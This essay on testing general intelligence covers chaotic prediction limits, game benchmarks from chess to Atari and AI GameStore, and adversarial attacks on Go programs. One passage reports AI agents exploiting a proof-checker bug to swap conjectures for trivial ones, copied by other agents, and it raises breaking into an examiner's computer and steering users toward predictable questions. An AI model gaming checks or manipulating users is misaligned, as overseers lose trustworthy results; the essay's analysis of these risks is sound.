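Some systems limit how far anyone can predict, however intelligent they are. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so a tiny error in measuring the starting state eventually ruins the forecast. The average rate of growth is called the Lyapunov exponent, written λ. A forecast stays within a chosen tolerance for about

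(1/λ) × ln(tolerance / initial error)

steps.

A simple example is the logistic map, a rule that turns a number x between 0 and 1 into 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.9943. For this rule λ is ln 2, so errors double at each step on average. The table shows how long a forecast stays within 0.1 of the true value.

| Error in the starting value | Steps predicted |
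|---|---|
| 10^-3 | about 7 |
| 10^-6 | about 17 |
| 10^-12 | about 37 |
| 10^-24 | about 76 |

Reducing the error in the starting value from 10^-6 to 10^-12 makes the forecast 20 steps longer, although the forecaster uses the same rule and understands it no better. Each extra decimal place adds about 3.3 steps. To predict 1,000 steps, a forecaster would need to know the starting value to about 302 decimal places.

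A more sophisticated method does not remove the limit. The logistic map has an exact formula for its nth value, sin²(2^n × θ), where sin²θ is the starting value. Using the formula avoids calculating the steps in between, but the factor 2^n still doubles any error in θ at every step.

Rounding has the same effect as a measurement error. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so even from an exact starting value, a program's predictions go wrong after about 50 steps. Using 32 digits roughly doubles that number. The predictions of a person who rounds every result to three decimal places go wrong after about seven steps, so the computer's lead of more than 40 steps comes entirely from extra digits.

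Genewein and colleagues list the finite precision of measurements among the fundamental limits on superintelligence, which weakens the claim that depth has no upper limit. If everyone starts from a measurement with an error of 10^-6, neither a person nor a superintelligence can reliably predict the logistic map much beyond 17 steps. Letting them choose their own instruments would make the depth score depend partly on how precise those instruments are.

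### Who supplies the states and moves?

Counting the steps in a solution requires first deciding what a step is. The rules define the steps in well-structured problems such as chess and the Tower of Hanoi, but in ill-structured problems the solver has to define them. Roitblat argues that general intelligence has to include this ability, because a general system must create its own set of possible moves.

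Roitblat thinks people do this part of the work for current AI systems. They choose the training data, the network design, the training task, the measure of success and often the prompt, while the machine adjusts numerical parameters to fit. He cites a medical study that compared doctors with a language model working alone. The researchers had spent considerable time refining the model's prompt, while doctors who used the model wrote their own prompts in a few minutes. He thinks much of the model's apparent advantage came from the researchers writing a better prompt.

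Good framing can also make a solution shorter. The psychologists Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon compared solving a problem to looking for a diamond in a dark room, where someone who has been groping around the floor might do better to look for the light switch. In the puzzle of the checkerboard with two missing corners, the colour argument plays the part of the light switch. A test that rewarded depth would favour the person who had searched more of the floor.

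Roitblat also claimed in 2025 that language models could report known solutions of this kind but could not find new ones. That now looks too strong. Genewein and colleagues' list of AI results from 2026 includes a proposed proof of an open conjecture about how much faster quantum computers can be. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets software check each step. A model could not simply have looked up such a proof. But people had stated the conjecture, and Lean's rules define what counts as a valid step, so the result is not evidence against his point about framing.

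Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a test of general intelligence in which an AI system would receive only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s and try to come up with general relativity. To succeed, it would have to replace the existing concepts of space, time and gravity, rather than choose from a list of permitted moves as it would in a game. The test would be difficult to run because its designers would need to train a capable system on old texts alone and make sure that no later physics had slipped in. A success would also be evidence from only one discovery.

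### When depth would be informative

A defender of the depth test can reply that the framing objection is strongest when the examiner supplies the rules. If a system instead received only observations from many unfamiliar domains, it would have to decide which quantities matter, work out how they change, and predict as far ahead as it can. Neither a stored table nor a program written for one of the domains would be useful.

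The logistic map becomes a much better test if the examiner hides the rule. A list of 50 successive values looks random, and looking for a trend over time won't help, but a solver who thinks to plot each value against the next will see that the points lie on a curve and can then recover the formula.

Predicting further ahead is a useful test here because long predictions magnify small mistakes in what the solver has learned. If a solver estimates the 4 in the formula as 3.99, its first prediction will be wrong by at most 0.0025, which is easy to overlook, but the error will pass 0.1 at around the seventh step. With an estimate of 3.9999, the error takes about 13 steps to pass 0.1. If two solvers have the same data and arithmetic, the one that predicts further has probably learned the better model.

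Even when the rule is hidden, the examiner does some of the framing by choosing what to record and what to ask. A harder version could provide raw video or a mixture of relevant and irrelevant measurements, and let the system decide what is worth predicting. It would also be harder to score, because two systems might reasonably predict different things.

### What a fair test would have to control

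The domains would have to be new, so that the systems could not have seen them in training. Examiners could generate them after training had finished and keep the rules secret. There should also be many domains with different kinds of rules, because otherwise a company could build a specialist program that fits equations to number sequences. The median depth across domains would show breadth better than the total.

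Every participant should get the same measurements, with the same precision. The number of steps predicted would still not be comparable between domains, because 17 steps is close to the limit for a chaotic system and trivial for a pendulum. Examiners could instead divide each result by the longest forecast that the data allow. A system that predicted 12 steps of the logistic map when 17 were possible would score about 70%. Since examiners would know the rule that generates the data, they could estimate the limit by running a simulation with slightly different starting values.

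Time, computing power and software should also be equal, or the examiners should report results separately for each level of help. This applies to the people tested too, because the machine's result is compared with theirs, and a person with a laptop can predict much further than one with a pencil. Genewein and colleagues face the same difficulty in defining superintelligence, because better technology keeps raising what people can do. They set the standard at what tens of thousands of coordinated experts could do in ten years with the technology of 2010. A depth test would need a more modest standard that is just as explicit.

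Scores also depend on the form of the answers. Chen notes that people tend to make relative predictions, such as a better harvest than last year's, while AI systems tend to give exact figures or probabilities. If the scoring rewards exact figures, people may lose because of how they express their predictions. But vague answers are easier to get right by luck. A guesser has a one in two chance of predicting a single binary digit and about a one in a million chance of predicting 20 in a row, so examiners should compare every score with what guessing would achieve.

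The system must not be able to influence what it predicts. Genewein and colleagues warn that a machine whose only goal was accurate prediction would have an incentive to make the world more predictable, for example by steering users towards questions with predictable answers. This is a risk when the system predicts the behaviour of people or markets, but not when a simulation has already produced the outcome and the system has no access to it.

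Finally, the test could include Chen's requirement that an intelligent system benefit from its predictions. For example, after a system had learned the logistic map, the examiner could let it change one value by up to 0.001 and ask it to bring the tenth value after that above 0.9. Because errors double at each step, such a small change is often enough. To choose the right change, the system has to predict the results of its own actions, as a person does when deciding to bring an umbrella.

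### Testing beyond the human level

Tests usually need someone who knows the right answers, which becomes a problem when a machine can do things that no person can. Genewein and colleagues describe designing a practical benchmark for general superhuman intelligence as an unsolved problem. Examiners can already measure superhuman play in a single game by having programs compete against each other. The hard part is measuring generality without simply collecting results on isolated tasks.

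They suggest creating tests automatically. One AI system could set problems that best distinguish other systems from each other, or examiners could use compression tasks such as SuperARC and keep making them more complex. Examiners could also measure progress on an open-ended goal such as scientific discovery. That would be closer to what people want from a superintelligence, but results would come slowly and depend partly on luck.

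Prediction has an advantage as a test because an examiner can check a forecast without being able to make it. The examiner can wait for the outcome of a real-world event, or run the simulation of an artificial domain to, say, the thousandth step. But the simulator itself would get a perfect score for predicting far ahead, although it is a narrow program that was given the rules. The test can therefore distinguish a general system from a simulator only if participants have to discover the rules themselves.

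A strong system may also get the answers without predicting them. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the automated proof checker let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one. Other agents soon copied the trick, although some objected and tried to alert the organisers. The equivalent in a depth test would be to break into the examiner's computer and read the hidden rule, which would let the system predict as far ahead as the simulator does.

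## Does mastering one game show general intelligence?

Mastering one game doesn't show general intelligence, because the skill may be useless for anything else. Programs have beaten the best human players at chess and Go and outscored a professional tester on dozens of Atari games. Yet a change as small as stopping the traffic in a road-crossing game can cut a trained program's score to zero, and an amateur has beaten a superhuman Go program with a strategy that people easily counter. Game results are better evidence when one learning method masters many games, although each program it produces may still be good at only one.

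### Why chess seemed to need general intelligence

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. Chess has far too many lines of play to examine them all, so they expected a strong program to need good rules of thumb for choosing which to follow. Such rules might also help with other problems.

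Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Progress was slow at first. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a hostile survey of the field, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) reports that the chess program written by Newell, Shaw and Simon lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960.

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program built only for chess would be able to beat everybody. He thought a program that could beat everybody would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as a person. If invited to play, it might reply, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

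Deep Blue, which searched about twelve plies ahead, proved him wrong, but all it could do was produce an extremely good next move. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that it couldn't answer even elementary questions about chess, such as whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one. A child who has just learned the rules can work out that it won't, because bishops move diagonally.

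Davis still thinks Hofstadter was right about something deeper, the importance of being able to step outside a problem and consider it from above. In his view, Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue, in 1996, by finding and exploiting the machine's weaknesses. Deep Blue could not study Kasparov in the same way, and its engineers had to make any changes to it.

### Racing fruit flies

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought programmers had wasted chess as a scientific experiment. In *AI as Sport* (1997), published in *Science* a month after Deep Blue's victory, he cited the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod's remark that chess is the Drosophila of AI. Drosophila is the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is cheap to keep and breeds quickly. McCarthy compared chess programmers to geneticists who had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies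 to race: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

He had particular losses in mind. Like people, early chess programs examined only promising moves, but around 1969 programmers found that their programs played better if they examined every move. An early Soviet program could also reject a move because a similar one had failed in a similar position, whereas later programs rejected the same bad moves millions of times. People also divide the board into regions, analyse each one and then consider how the regions interact, which chess programs had never needed to do.

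McCarthy suggested imagining a board 8 squares deep and 32 wide. He thought that people would play on it almost as well as on a normal board, but that the programs of 1997 could not search deeply enough. If quadrupling the width gave each side four times as many moves per turn, a twelve-ply search would take about 4,000 times as long, even with ideal pruning. The wide board is an early proposal for a changed-game test, in which the examiner alters a familiar game to see whether players can still play it well.

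He also wanted tournaments to limit computing power severely, perhaps to one second a move on a single type of machine. Such a limit would reward better methods, but only for a while, because machines improve. Kasparov wrote after the 2018 world championship that a smartphone app could be stronger than Deep Blue.

McCarthy expected Go to force programmers back to the neglected ideas, since a position can have up to 361 moves and he considered dividing the board "absolutely necessary". He was right that examining every move would not be enough. But DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 by relying on neural networks, as AlphaZero later did, without a hand-written procedure for dividing the board.

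### Forty-nine games, then fifty-seven

Atari video games from the 1970s and 1980s gave researchers a way to try one learning method on many tasks. DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, which the company described in *Nature* in 2015, received the picture on the screen and the score. For each possible joystick action, it estimated the total points that would follow. After every action it moved its estimate towards

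r + γ × M,

where r is the points just earned, M is the highest estimate for any action on the next screen, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives distant points less weight. Repeating this correction millions of times passes information about a reward back to the earlier actions that led to it.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake and colleagues, 2016) reports that the DQN reached human level on 29 of 49 games. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, puts the figure at 47%, or 23 games. The larger figure includes games on which the DQN scored somewhat below the professional tester, because DeepMind counted any score above 75% of the tester's as human level.

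The remaining games were hard for two main reasons. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of correct actions to earn the first points, so a program that acts at random never learns which actions are worth taking. In Skiing, the penalties for missed gates arrive only at the end of the run. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has almost no effect on the program's estimate of future reward, but at 0.9999 it keeps about 90% of its weight.

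*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) described the first system to beat the standard human score on every game in a larger set of 57. The best earlier systems had beaten it on 51 or 52 games and often learned nothing on the rest. Agent57 gives itself extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens, and it learns 32 styles of play that range from heavy exploration to pure score-seeking. A separate controller favours the styles that have recently earned the most points.

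Researchers usually report a human-normalised score,

100 × (program − random) / (human − random),

so random play gets 0% and the tester gets 100%. On Frostbite, where random play earns about 66 points and the tester averaged 4,335, a program with 2,200 points would get 50%. Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the human scores may understate what people can achieve. Beating them on all 57 games therefore doesn't mean beating the best human players.

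### Hours of play

Agent57 needed an enormous amount of practice. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) compares it, after one billion and 90 billion frames of training, with a later agent called MEME. At 60 frames a second, those totals equal about 193 days and 47 years of continuous play. The table shows average scores on four games.

| Game | Agent57, 1 billion frames | Agent57, 90 billion frames | MEME, 1 billion frames |
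|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 3,094 | 252,890 | 83,683 |
| Asteroids | 2,423 | 105,058 | 364,492 |
| Surround | −8.6 | 8.8 | 9.8 |
| Wizard of Wor | 3,402 | 134,441 | 71,942 |

With equal practice, MEME was far better than Agent57 on all four games. An examiner who saw only the 90-billion-frame scores might conclude that Agent57 was far better at Alien.

Lake and colleagues made the best-known comparison with people, using the game Frostbite. The player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo before time runs out, while avoiding bears and other hazards. The DQN trained for about 924 hours and a professional player practised for about two, but the DQN scored less than 10% of the professional's score. Improved versions later reached 83% and 96%, but one of them scored below 3.5% after two hours and only 46% after 231 hours.

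Two of the researchers watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube, then practised the game for 15 to 20 minutes. Their best scores were 7,810 and 6,710, compared with the professional's average of 4,335 over 30 sessions. Lake and colleagues call the experiment informal, and single best scores are not comparable to an average, but the results make it hard to believe that people need anything like 900 hours to learn the game.

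They suggest that people quickly form a theory of the game. A beginner sees objects, guesses which are dangerous, and works out that the growing igloo is the goal. The DQN relied on the points that Frostbite awards for each new floe. Without those points, it would have had to complete an igloo by accident before it could learn that igloos were worth building.

One of the paper's reviewers objected that people and the DQN were not really doing the same task. An adult starts Frostbite knowing what ice is, with decades of experience of seeing, moving and falling into things. On this view, the DQN started with almost nothing and spent some of its 924 hours learning what the human already knew. This is a good objection to using hours of practice as a measure of the learning method alone, but it is less persuasive as a defence of the trained player, because a system with general intelligence should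 have useful knowledge to bring to a new game.

The gap in practice time has also narrowed. In 2021 a system called EfficientZero beat the human score on the typical game in a set of 26 after about two hours of play on each. An objection based only on the DQN's slow learning therefore no longer holds, but whether a skill survives changes to the game is a separate question.

### What happens when the game changes

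Lake and colleagues also predicted that changing the colour or appearance of objects would ruin the DQN's play unless it retrained. Tests of other learning agents soon showed similar weaknesses. In 2017 researchers at the company Vicarious trained a network to play Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. When they moved the paddle up by a few pixels, the network played very badly.

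*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) extends this kind of test to many Atari games. The table shows some results for three trained agents.

| Game | First agent | Second agent | Third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 31 | 33 | 33 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped at the edge | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Fishing Derby | 41 | 20 | −81 |
| Fishing Derby, fish on different sides | −98 | 23 | −86 |
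| Frostbite | 301 | 278 | 290 |
| Frostbite, floes moved | 9 | 11 | 4 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and earns a point for each crossing. Stopping the traffic at the edge makes the game easier for anyone who understands the goal. With this change, the first agent did better, but the other two never crossed. They had presumably learned to react to moving cars and had no useful response to an empty road. They had scored slightly higher than the first agent in the ordinary game, so those scores did not indicate that they would fail.

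The damage varied widely. In Breakout, the first agent scored 413 when all the bricks were red but only 4 when the paddle and ball were red. The third agent scored 278 and 256 under the same changes. The Frostbite result is less informative than it looks, because all three agents played the ordinary game poorly, scoring around 300, far below the professional's average.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

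An opponent can also lead a program into unfamiliar situations without changing any rules. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman strength.

Human amateurs could easily beat the attacker at Go. It won against KataGo mainly by getting it to form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounding the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned the method and used it in 2023 to win 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play.

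KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, so a single ranking of playing strength cannot represent these results. A program can also be superhuman against every opponent it normally plays and still misjudge a type of position that a club player would understand.

Attempts to fix the weakness have had limited success. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on examples of the ring attack, which KataGo's developers had already done; repeated rounds of training against new attackers; and a different kind of neural network. The defences stopped some known attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91%, 81% and 78% of games against the three defended programs. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring attack.

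Losing to the attacker does not show that KataGo had learned nothing about Go. The attacker practised against a fixed copy of KataGo, and a person who had to play the same way for millions of games would probably have exploitable habits too. But a person who lost a large group to the ring trick would look out for it in the next game, while KataGo could not learn from a defeat until its developers retrained it.

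### Where a high score can come from

A program with almost unlimited practice can learn good responses to the most common situations without learning why they work. It can still do well as long as the test contains the same situations. Chess and Go are particularly suited to this kind of learning because their rules never change and a computer can simulate them exactly, so a program can play itself as often as its owners can afford.

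A program can also play a game well because its engineers supplied the knowledge it needed. Julian Togelius's *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016) describes a car-racing competition in which the entries improved every year while relying less on AI. In the early years, the leading programs used simulated evolution to train a neural network to keep the car on the track. Later, most of the best programs kept the car on the track with simple hand-written rules and used learning only to memorise the track's shape. Togelius warns that researchers can tune a system in the same way for well-known Atari games.

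A high score in one game can't show whether the skill will transfer to anything else. François Chollet designed his ARC-AGI puzzles to reflect a similar distinction between skill at a task and the ability to acquire new skills.

### One learning method for several games

The most substantial reply is that critics overlook how these systems learn. AlphaZero mastered Go and the Japanese game shogi with the same learning method it used for chess. Its successor, MuZero, did not need the rules to plan. It learned a model of each game that predicted rewards and good moves, and it beat the human score on 51 of 57 Atari games. Comparing these systems to the calculator that adds ten-digit numbers leaves out what is new about them, because the calculator can't be retrained to do anything else.

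In *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, Kasparov was hopeful about AlphaZero and thought its approach could be repeated in any field "where virtual knowledge can be generated". That condition excludes many activities, such as running a company or raising a child, because a program can't try them a million times to see what works, as it can overnight with Go. Kasparov also expected such systems to miss exceptions to their own rules, even in chess. The ring attack on KataGo, a Go program that learned largely by AlphaZero's methods, is a good example.

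AlphaZero used the same learning method for chess, shogi and Go, but it trained a separate network for each game, and the one that mastered chess could not play shogi. Its results therefore support the claim that the method is general, at least for problems that a computer can simulate. A test, however, is usually meant to assess a finished system. To support the same claim about a finished system, examiners would have to give that system a new game.

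### Do critics move the goalposts?

Defenders of AI complain that critics abandon a test as soon as a machine passes it. People had long treated chess as a supreme test of intellect, but after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, many of them said it proved very little. Time's *How Hard Is Chess* compared Deep Blue to a mechanical calculator and concluded that chess, like arithmetic, does not require a mind. *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* notes that even IBM played down its machine's intelligence, and calls it surprising that something could beat the greatest player in history "and yet be fundamentally stupid".

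After Deep Blue's chess result, some critics proposed a new test. According to Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, the logician Selmer Bringsjord argued that chess can in theory be reduced to mathematical operations, and that the true test is creativity, such as the ability to write fiction. Language models now write stories on request, so his test faces the same doubts as chess about whether it measures general intelligence.

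The complaint is fair only against people who had accepted chess as a test, and several prominent critics had not. McCarthy wrote in a 1989 draft, *Some Drosophilae of Artificial Intelligence*, that chess programming had taken on the character of a sport and a business. The draft also notes that Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, had beaten a grandmaster with millions of times as much computation as its opponent used. McCarthy's 1997 objection was therefore at least eight years old. In a review apparently written between the two Kasparov matches, Davis already described Deep Blue as built on "the narrowest possible principles".

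Dreyfus's record is mixed. In 1965 he objected to researchers who took success in one kind of task as a sign of coming success in others, and the later history of chess supports him. But he also argued that chess itself was largely out of reach. To judge whether a piece is in danger, he said, a program must consider what defends it, who is attacking and whether checkmate threatens, and each of those depends on which pieces are in danger. He thought a program would have to use crude definitions or reason in a circle. Deep Blue largely avoided the problem by playing out billions of continuations and checking which pieces were captured. Wilson Quarterly says that Dreyfus was still dismissing formidable chess computers as science fiction in 1992, three years after McCarthy noted Deep Thought's win.

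Hofstadter accepted chess as a test of general intelligence and later rejected it. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he says in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, because we learn nothing from the machine about how Kasparov understands a chessboard. He was right to reject the test once a narrow program had passed it. The mistake was the original claim that only general intelligence could pass, and people who made this mistake should be less confident about the next task they choose.

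Critics can protect themselves from the charge by saying in advance what would change their minds. Lake and colleagues did this in 2016 by listing new goals for a Frostbite player, such as getting the lowest possible score, coming as close as possible to 1,000 points without going over, beating a friend by only a little, and teaching someone else to play. People can switch to any of these goals with little or no practice. If a machine that had learned only the ordinary game could do the same, anyone who had endorsed the list would have to count that as evidence of flexible intelligence.

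## Are many games, or games nobody has seen, a better test?

Many games test general intelligence better than one, because a program built for one game will probably fail the others. Games that nobody has seen are better still, because engineers can't prepare a program for each of them. The results also depend on who chooses the games, what the player already knows and how much the surrounding software helps. Early in 2026, leading models averaged less than a tenth of a typical person's score on 100 newly written games. In July, models failed to improve with practice at an obscure board game, but by October newer models were improving.

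### The Legg–Hutter measure

In principle, a test could cover every game and every other task that a computer can simulate. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, describe a measure of this kind, which they call universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which at each step sends the agent an observation and a reward and receives an action. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale with a fixed maximum. K(μ) is the environment's algorithmic complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity. The sum Σ runs over all computable environments.

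Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight for two reasons. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. The weighting also rewards agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

Suppose there were only three environments, with unrealistically short programs. In the first, pressing the left button always earns the reward. In the second, pressing the lit button earns the reward, and the left button is lit half the time. The third is a maze. The maximum reward in each is 1.

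| Environment | Length in bits | Weight | Program that always presses left | Program that only solves mazes | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left button | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Lit button | 3 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Maze | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Υ | | | 0.313 | 0.031 | 0.325 |

The learner wins narrowly. If it had earned 0.75 in every environment, it would have scored 0.305 and lost to a program that only presses left. A high score therefore reflects breadth only if the simplest environments don't dominate the total.

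Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no procedure can calculate K for every environment. To prove that a 50-bit program is the shortest for an environment, a researcher would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those never stop running, and no general method can identify which.

The measure also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer for which the programs are written. On a different machine, the maze might take 2 bits and the left-button environment 5. The maze program would then score 0.25 and the left-pressing program only 0.094, which reverses their order. The learner would still score 0.325, because it does equally well in every environment.

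A program for one machine will run on another if a translator is added to it, so switching machines can change K by at most the translator's length. But even a 100-bit translator could change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

Despite these problems, the measure has an advantage over tests that ask a system to continue a sequence, because in those tests its answers don't affect what comes next. Legg and Hutter object that success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator", because actions change the situations an agent later faces.

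### Replacing all environments with games

Four years later, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) proposed a practical version of the measure in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*. They replaced the set of all environments with games written in a game description language, a programming language for stating rules. They chose games because most have a built-in score, run quickly on a computer, and suit both weak and strong players. Games also vary widely. A chess player sees the whole board, while a Battleships player has to guess what is hidden and remember earlier results.

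To get a complexity they could calculate, Schaul and colleagues used

K(μ) = l(μ) + log τ(μ),

where l is the length of the game's description and τ is the time a computer needs to run the game once. With logarithms to base 2, a game that takes a million computing steps has a complexity about 10 bits higher than an equally long description of a game that takes a thousand. The slower game therefore gets about a thousandth of the weight.

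The original measure also ignored how long the agent takes to think, so an agent that needed a billion years per move could get a perfect score. Schaul and colleagues give every agent a fixed amount of time for each game. The agent decides when to stop practising and switch permanently to an evaluation phase, which is the only part scored. They considered scoring improvement instead, but an agent could then do best by playing badly on purpose at the start.

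The examiner can run a sample of games instead of every one. A computer draws games at random, with simpler ones more likely to come up, and averages the agent's scores. If scores range from 0 to 1, the standard error is at most 0.05 after 100 games and 0.005 after 10,000.

One objection is that most randomly generated games would be trivial or impossible. Schaul and colleagues reply that all competent agents would tie on those games, so the interesting ones would decide the ranking. This is true, but if only one game in a hundred is interesting, a sample of 100 contains about one that helps separate the agents.

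The choice of language also raises the problem of the reference machine again. The rules of tic-tac-toe take two pages in the language used for a competition at Stanford University, but six lines in Ludi, a language specialised for board games. The choice therefore affects which games count as simple. Schaul and colleagues accept this and suggest holding several competitions with different languages.

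### Competitions with unseen games

The Stanford language belongs to a field called general game playing, in which a program must play games its programmers did not know about. *Regular Games* describes the field as a version of AGI research confined to games. An annual competition with a $10,000 prize began in 2005. According to IEEE Spectrum, the programs face their opponents after reading only the rulebook.

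General game playing takes a kind of generality that AlphaZero lacks. Engineers had to design the input and output of AlphaZero's network by hand for each game, whereas a general game player works them out from the rules, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. But a program that has the full rules can start searching the game tree immediately, much as a chess program does. Schaul and colleagues object that the Stanford competition therefore favours reasoning over learning from experience. In their test, the agent would have to discover the rules by playing.

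Researchers later extended the idea to video games, with a competition of Atari-style games. In general game playing, a program may receive a simulator instead of the written rules. It can then see the result of a move before committing to it, which a person playing an unfamiliar video game can't do.

In the test that Adams and colleagues proposed in 2012, the system gets only the picture, the sound and a controller, without the rules, a simulator or access to the game's code. It learns what the game is about by experimenting with the controls, and the score serves as a signal of pleasure or pain. Examiners measure how long it takes to learn and how well it plays. The games would range from Pong to three-dimensional adventures such as Tomb Raider, and would include some that the system's developers had never seen. The usual Atari results don't meet that last condition, because researchers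 knew those games in advance.

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (September 2026) calls playing unseen games from the rules alone "an enduring challenge". In that project, language models write and improve search programs that are meant to work across board games, games of chance and games with hidden information. This complicates any claim about generality, because the finished program plays the games without the language model that wrote it.

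### AI GameStore

The largest recent test of this kind uses games made for people. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose measuring general intelligence by how well a system learns to play any game people could design and enjoy, compared with people given the same playing time. They argue that games are miniature versions of real activities and together exercise nearly every human skill.

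The researchers began with the 100 most popular App Store games in each of five categories in 15 countries, 7,500 entries in all, and added 500 independent games from the online shop Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then narrowed these to 100 games that would suit a short test with a numerical score and didn't require specialist knowledge, as poker does.

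Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each game from a description. Every version had to work with a keyboard, keep score, allow pauses and get harder with each level. After automatic tests for bugs, the researchers played the games and asked the model for corrections, averaging 4.7 rounds per game. A game took about 30 minutes to produce. When 25 people rated how closely the mechanics of ten copies matched those of the originals, the average was 86 out of 100, compared with 17 for unrelated games.

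For the human baseline, 106 people recruited online each played ten of the games for two minutes. Each game therefore had only about eleven human players, and none could return for a second session.

The seven models played the same two minutes of game time, but the harness paused the game after every second and gave the model a description of the game, recent screenshots, its previous actions and its own notes. The model then chose which keys to press in each fifth of the next second. Many models took at least 20 minutes to finish a game.

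Ying and colleagues scaled the scores so that the median human score in each game was 100, then combined each model's results with a geometric mean, which stops a few very high scores from dominating the average.

| Model | Score over 100 games |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.9 |
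| Qwen3-VL-32B | 4.7 |

The differences among the first six are not statistically significant. A score of about 8 doesn't mean a model reached 8% of the human level in a typical game. Ying and colleagues counted any result below 1 as 1, so a model that matched people on half the games and failed completely on the rest would score only 10. The models tested made almost no progress on 30% to 40% of the games and scored between 10% and 30% of the human median on most of the others. They beat the median person at a handful of easy games.

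Models did worst on games that required memory, planning, or working out hidden rules by playing. In a puzzle about sorting coloured liquids, GPT-5.2 kept trying to pour one colour onto another, which the game never allowed. People made the same mistake at first but soon stopped. In a game based on Angry Birds, GPT-5.2 often fired horizontally, as if there were no gravity, or away from the target.

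The evidence about particular abilities is weak, because planning was the main demand in only four games, hidden rules in three, social reasoning in one and memory in none. The evidence for a large overall gap is much stronger. Slow reactions don't explain the gap, because models did no better on games that needed little precise timing.

All seven models date from 2025, so their scores are a baseline for measuring progress and are weak evidence about the best systems in late 2026. Scores may also depend on the harness. On the ten public games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12.5 with the programming harness Claude Code, while Opus 4.5 had scored 5.9 with the standard one. Both the model and the harness changed, so this comparison can't show how much each contributed.

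### Game Arena and Pokémon

Other tests have general-purpose models play famous games. Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, launched Game Arena with Google DeepMind in 2025, starting with chess. Chessdom reports that the models received each position as text, with no tools and no check on whether their moves were legal. OpenAI's o3 won the opening exhibition by beating xAI's Grok 4, according to *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final*. A knockout with eight players depends heavily on luck, so the official ranking comes from many matches between every pair of models, as Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains.

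In February 2026 Game Arena added poker and Werewolf, a game in which a team of villagers tries to identify the hidden werewolves through conversation. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash then held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf. Kelly argues that success at several games demonstrates several different abilities. Werewolf does test persuasion and lie detection, which chess leaves out. But the models compete against each other, so first place shows only that a model beats other models. A model that can deceive other models may be less successful at deceiving people.

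Another problem is that chess is already familiar to the models. Kelly notes that their written reasoning about chess includes ideas such as king safety and pawn structure. Chess books explain these ideas, so using them doesn't show that a model can work out an unfamiliar game.

Pokémon became a popular informal test in 2025, partly because a playthrough takes a person dozens of hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three of the eight badges in Pokémon Red, and Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue. These results don't show which model was better, because the harnesses differed. Gemini's harness, built by an independent developer, read information from the game's memory, mapped the places the model had visited, and provided helpers for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles. Players have also published complete guides to both games.

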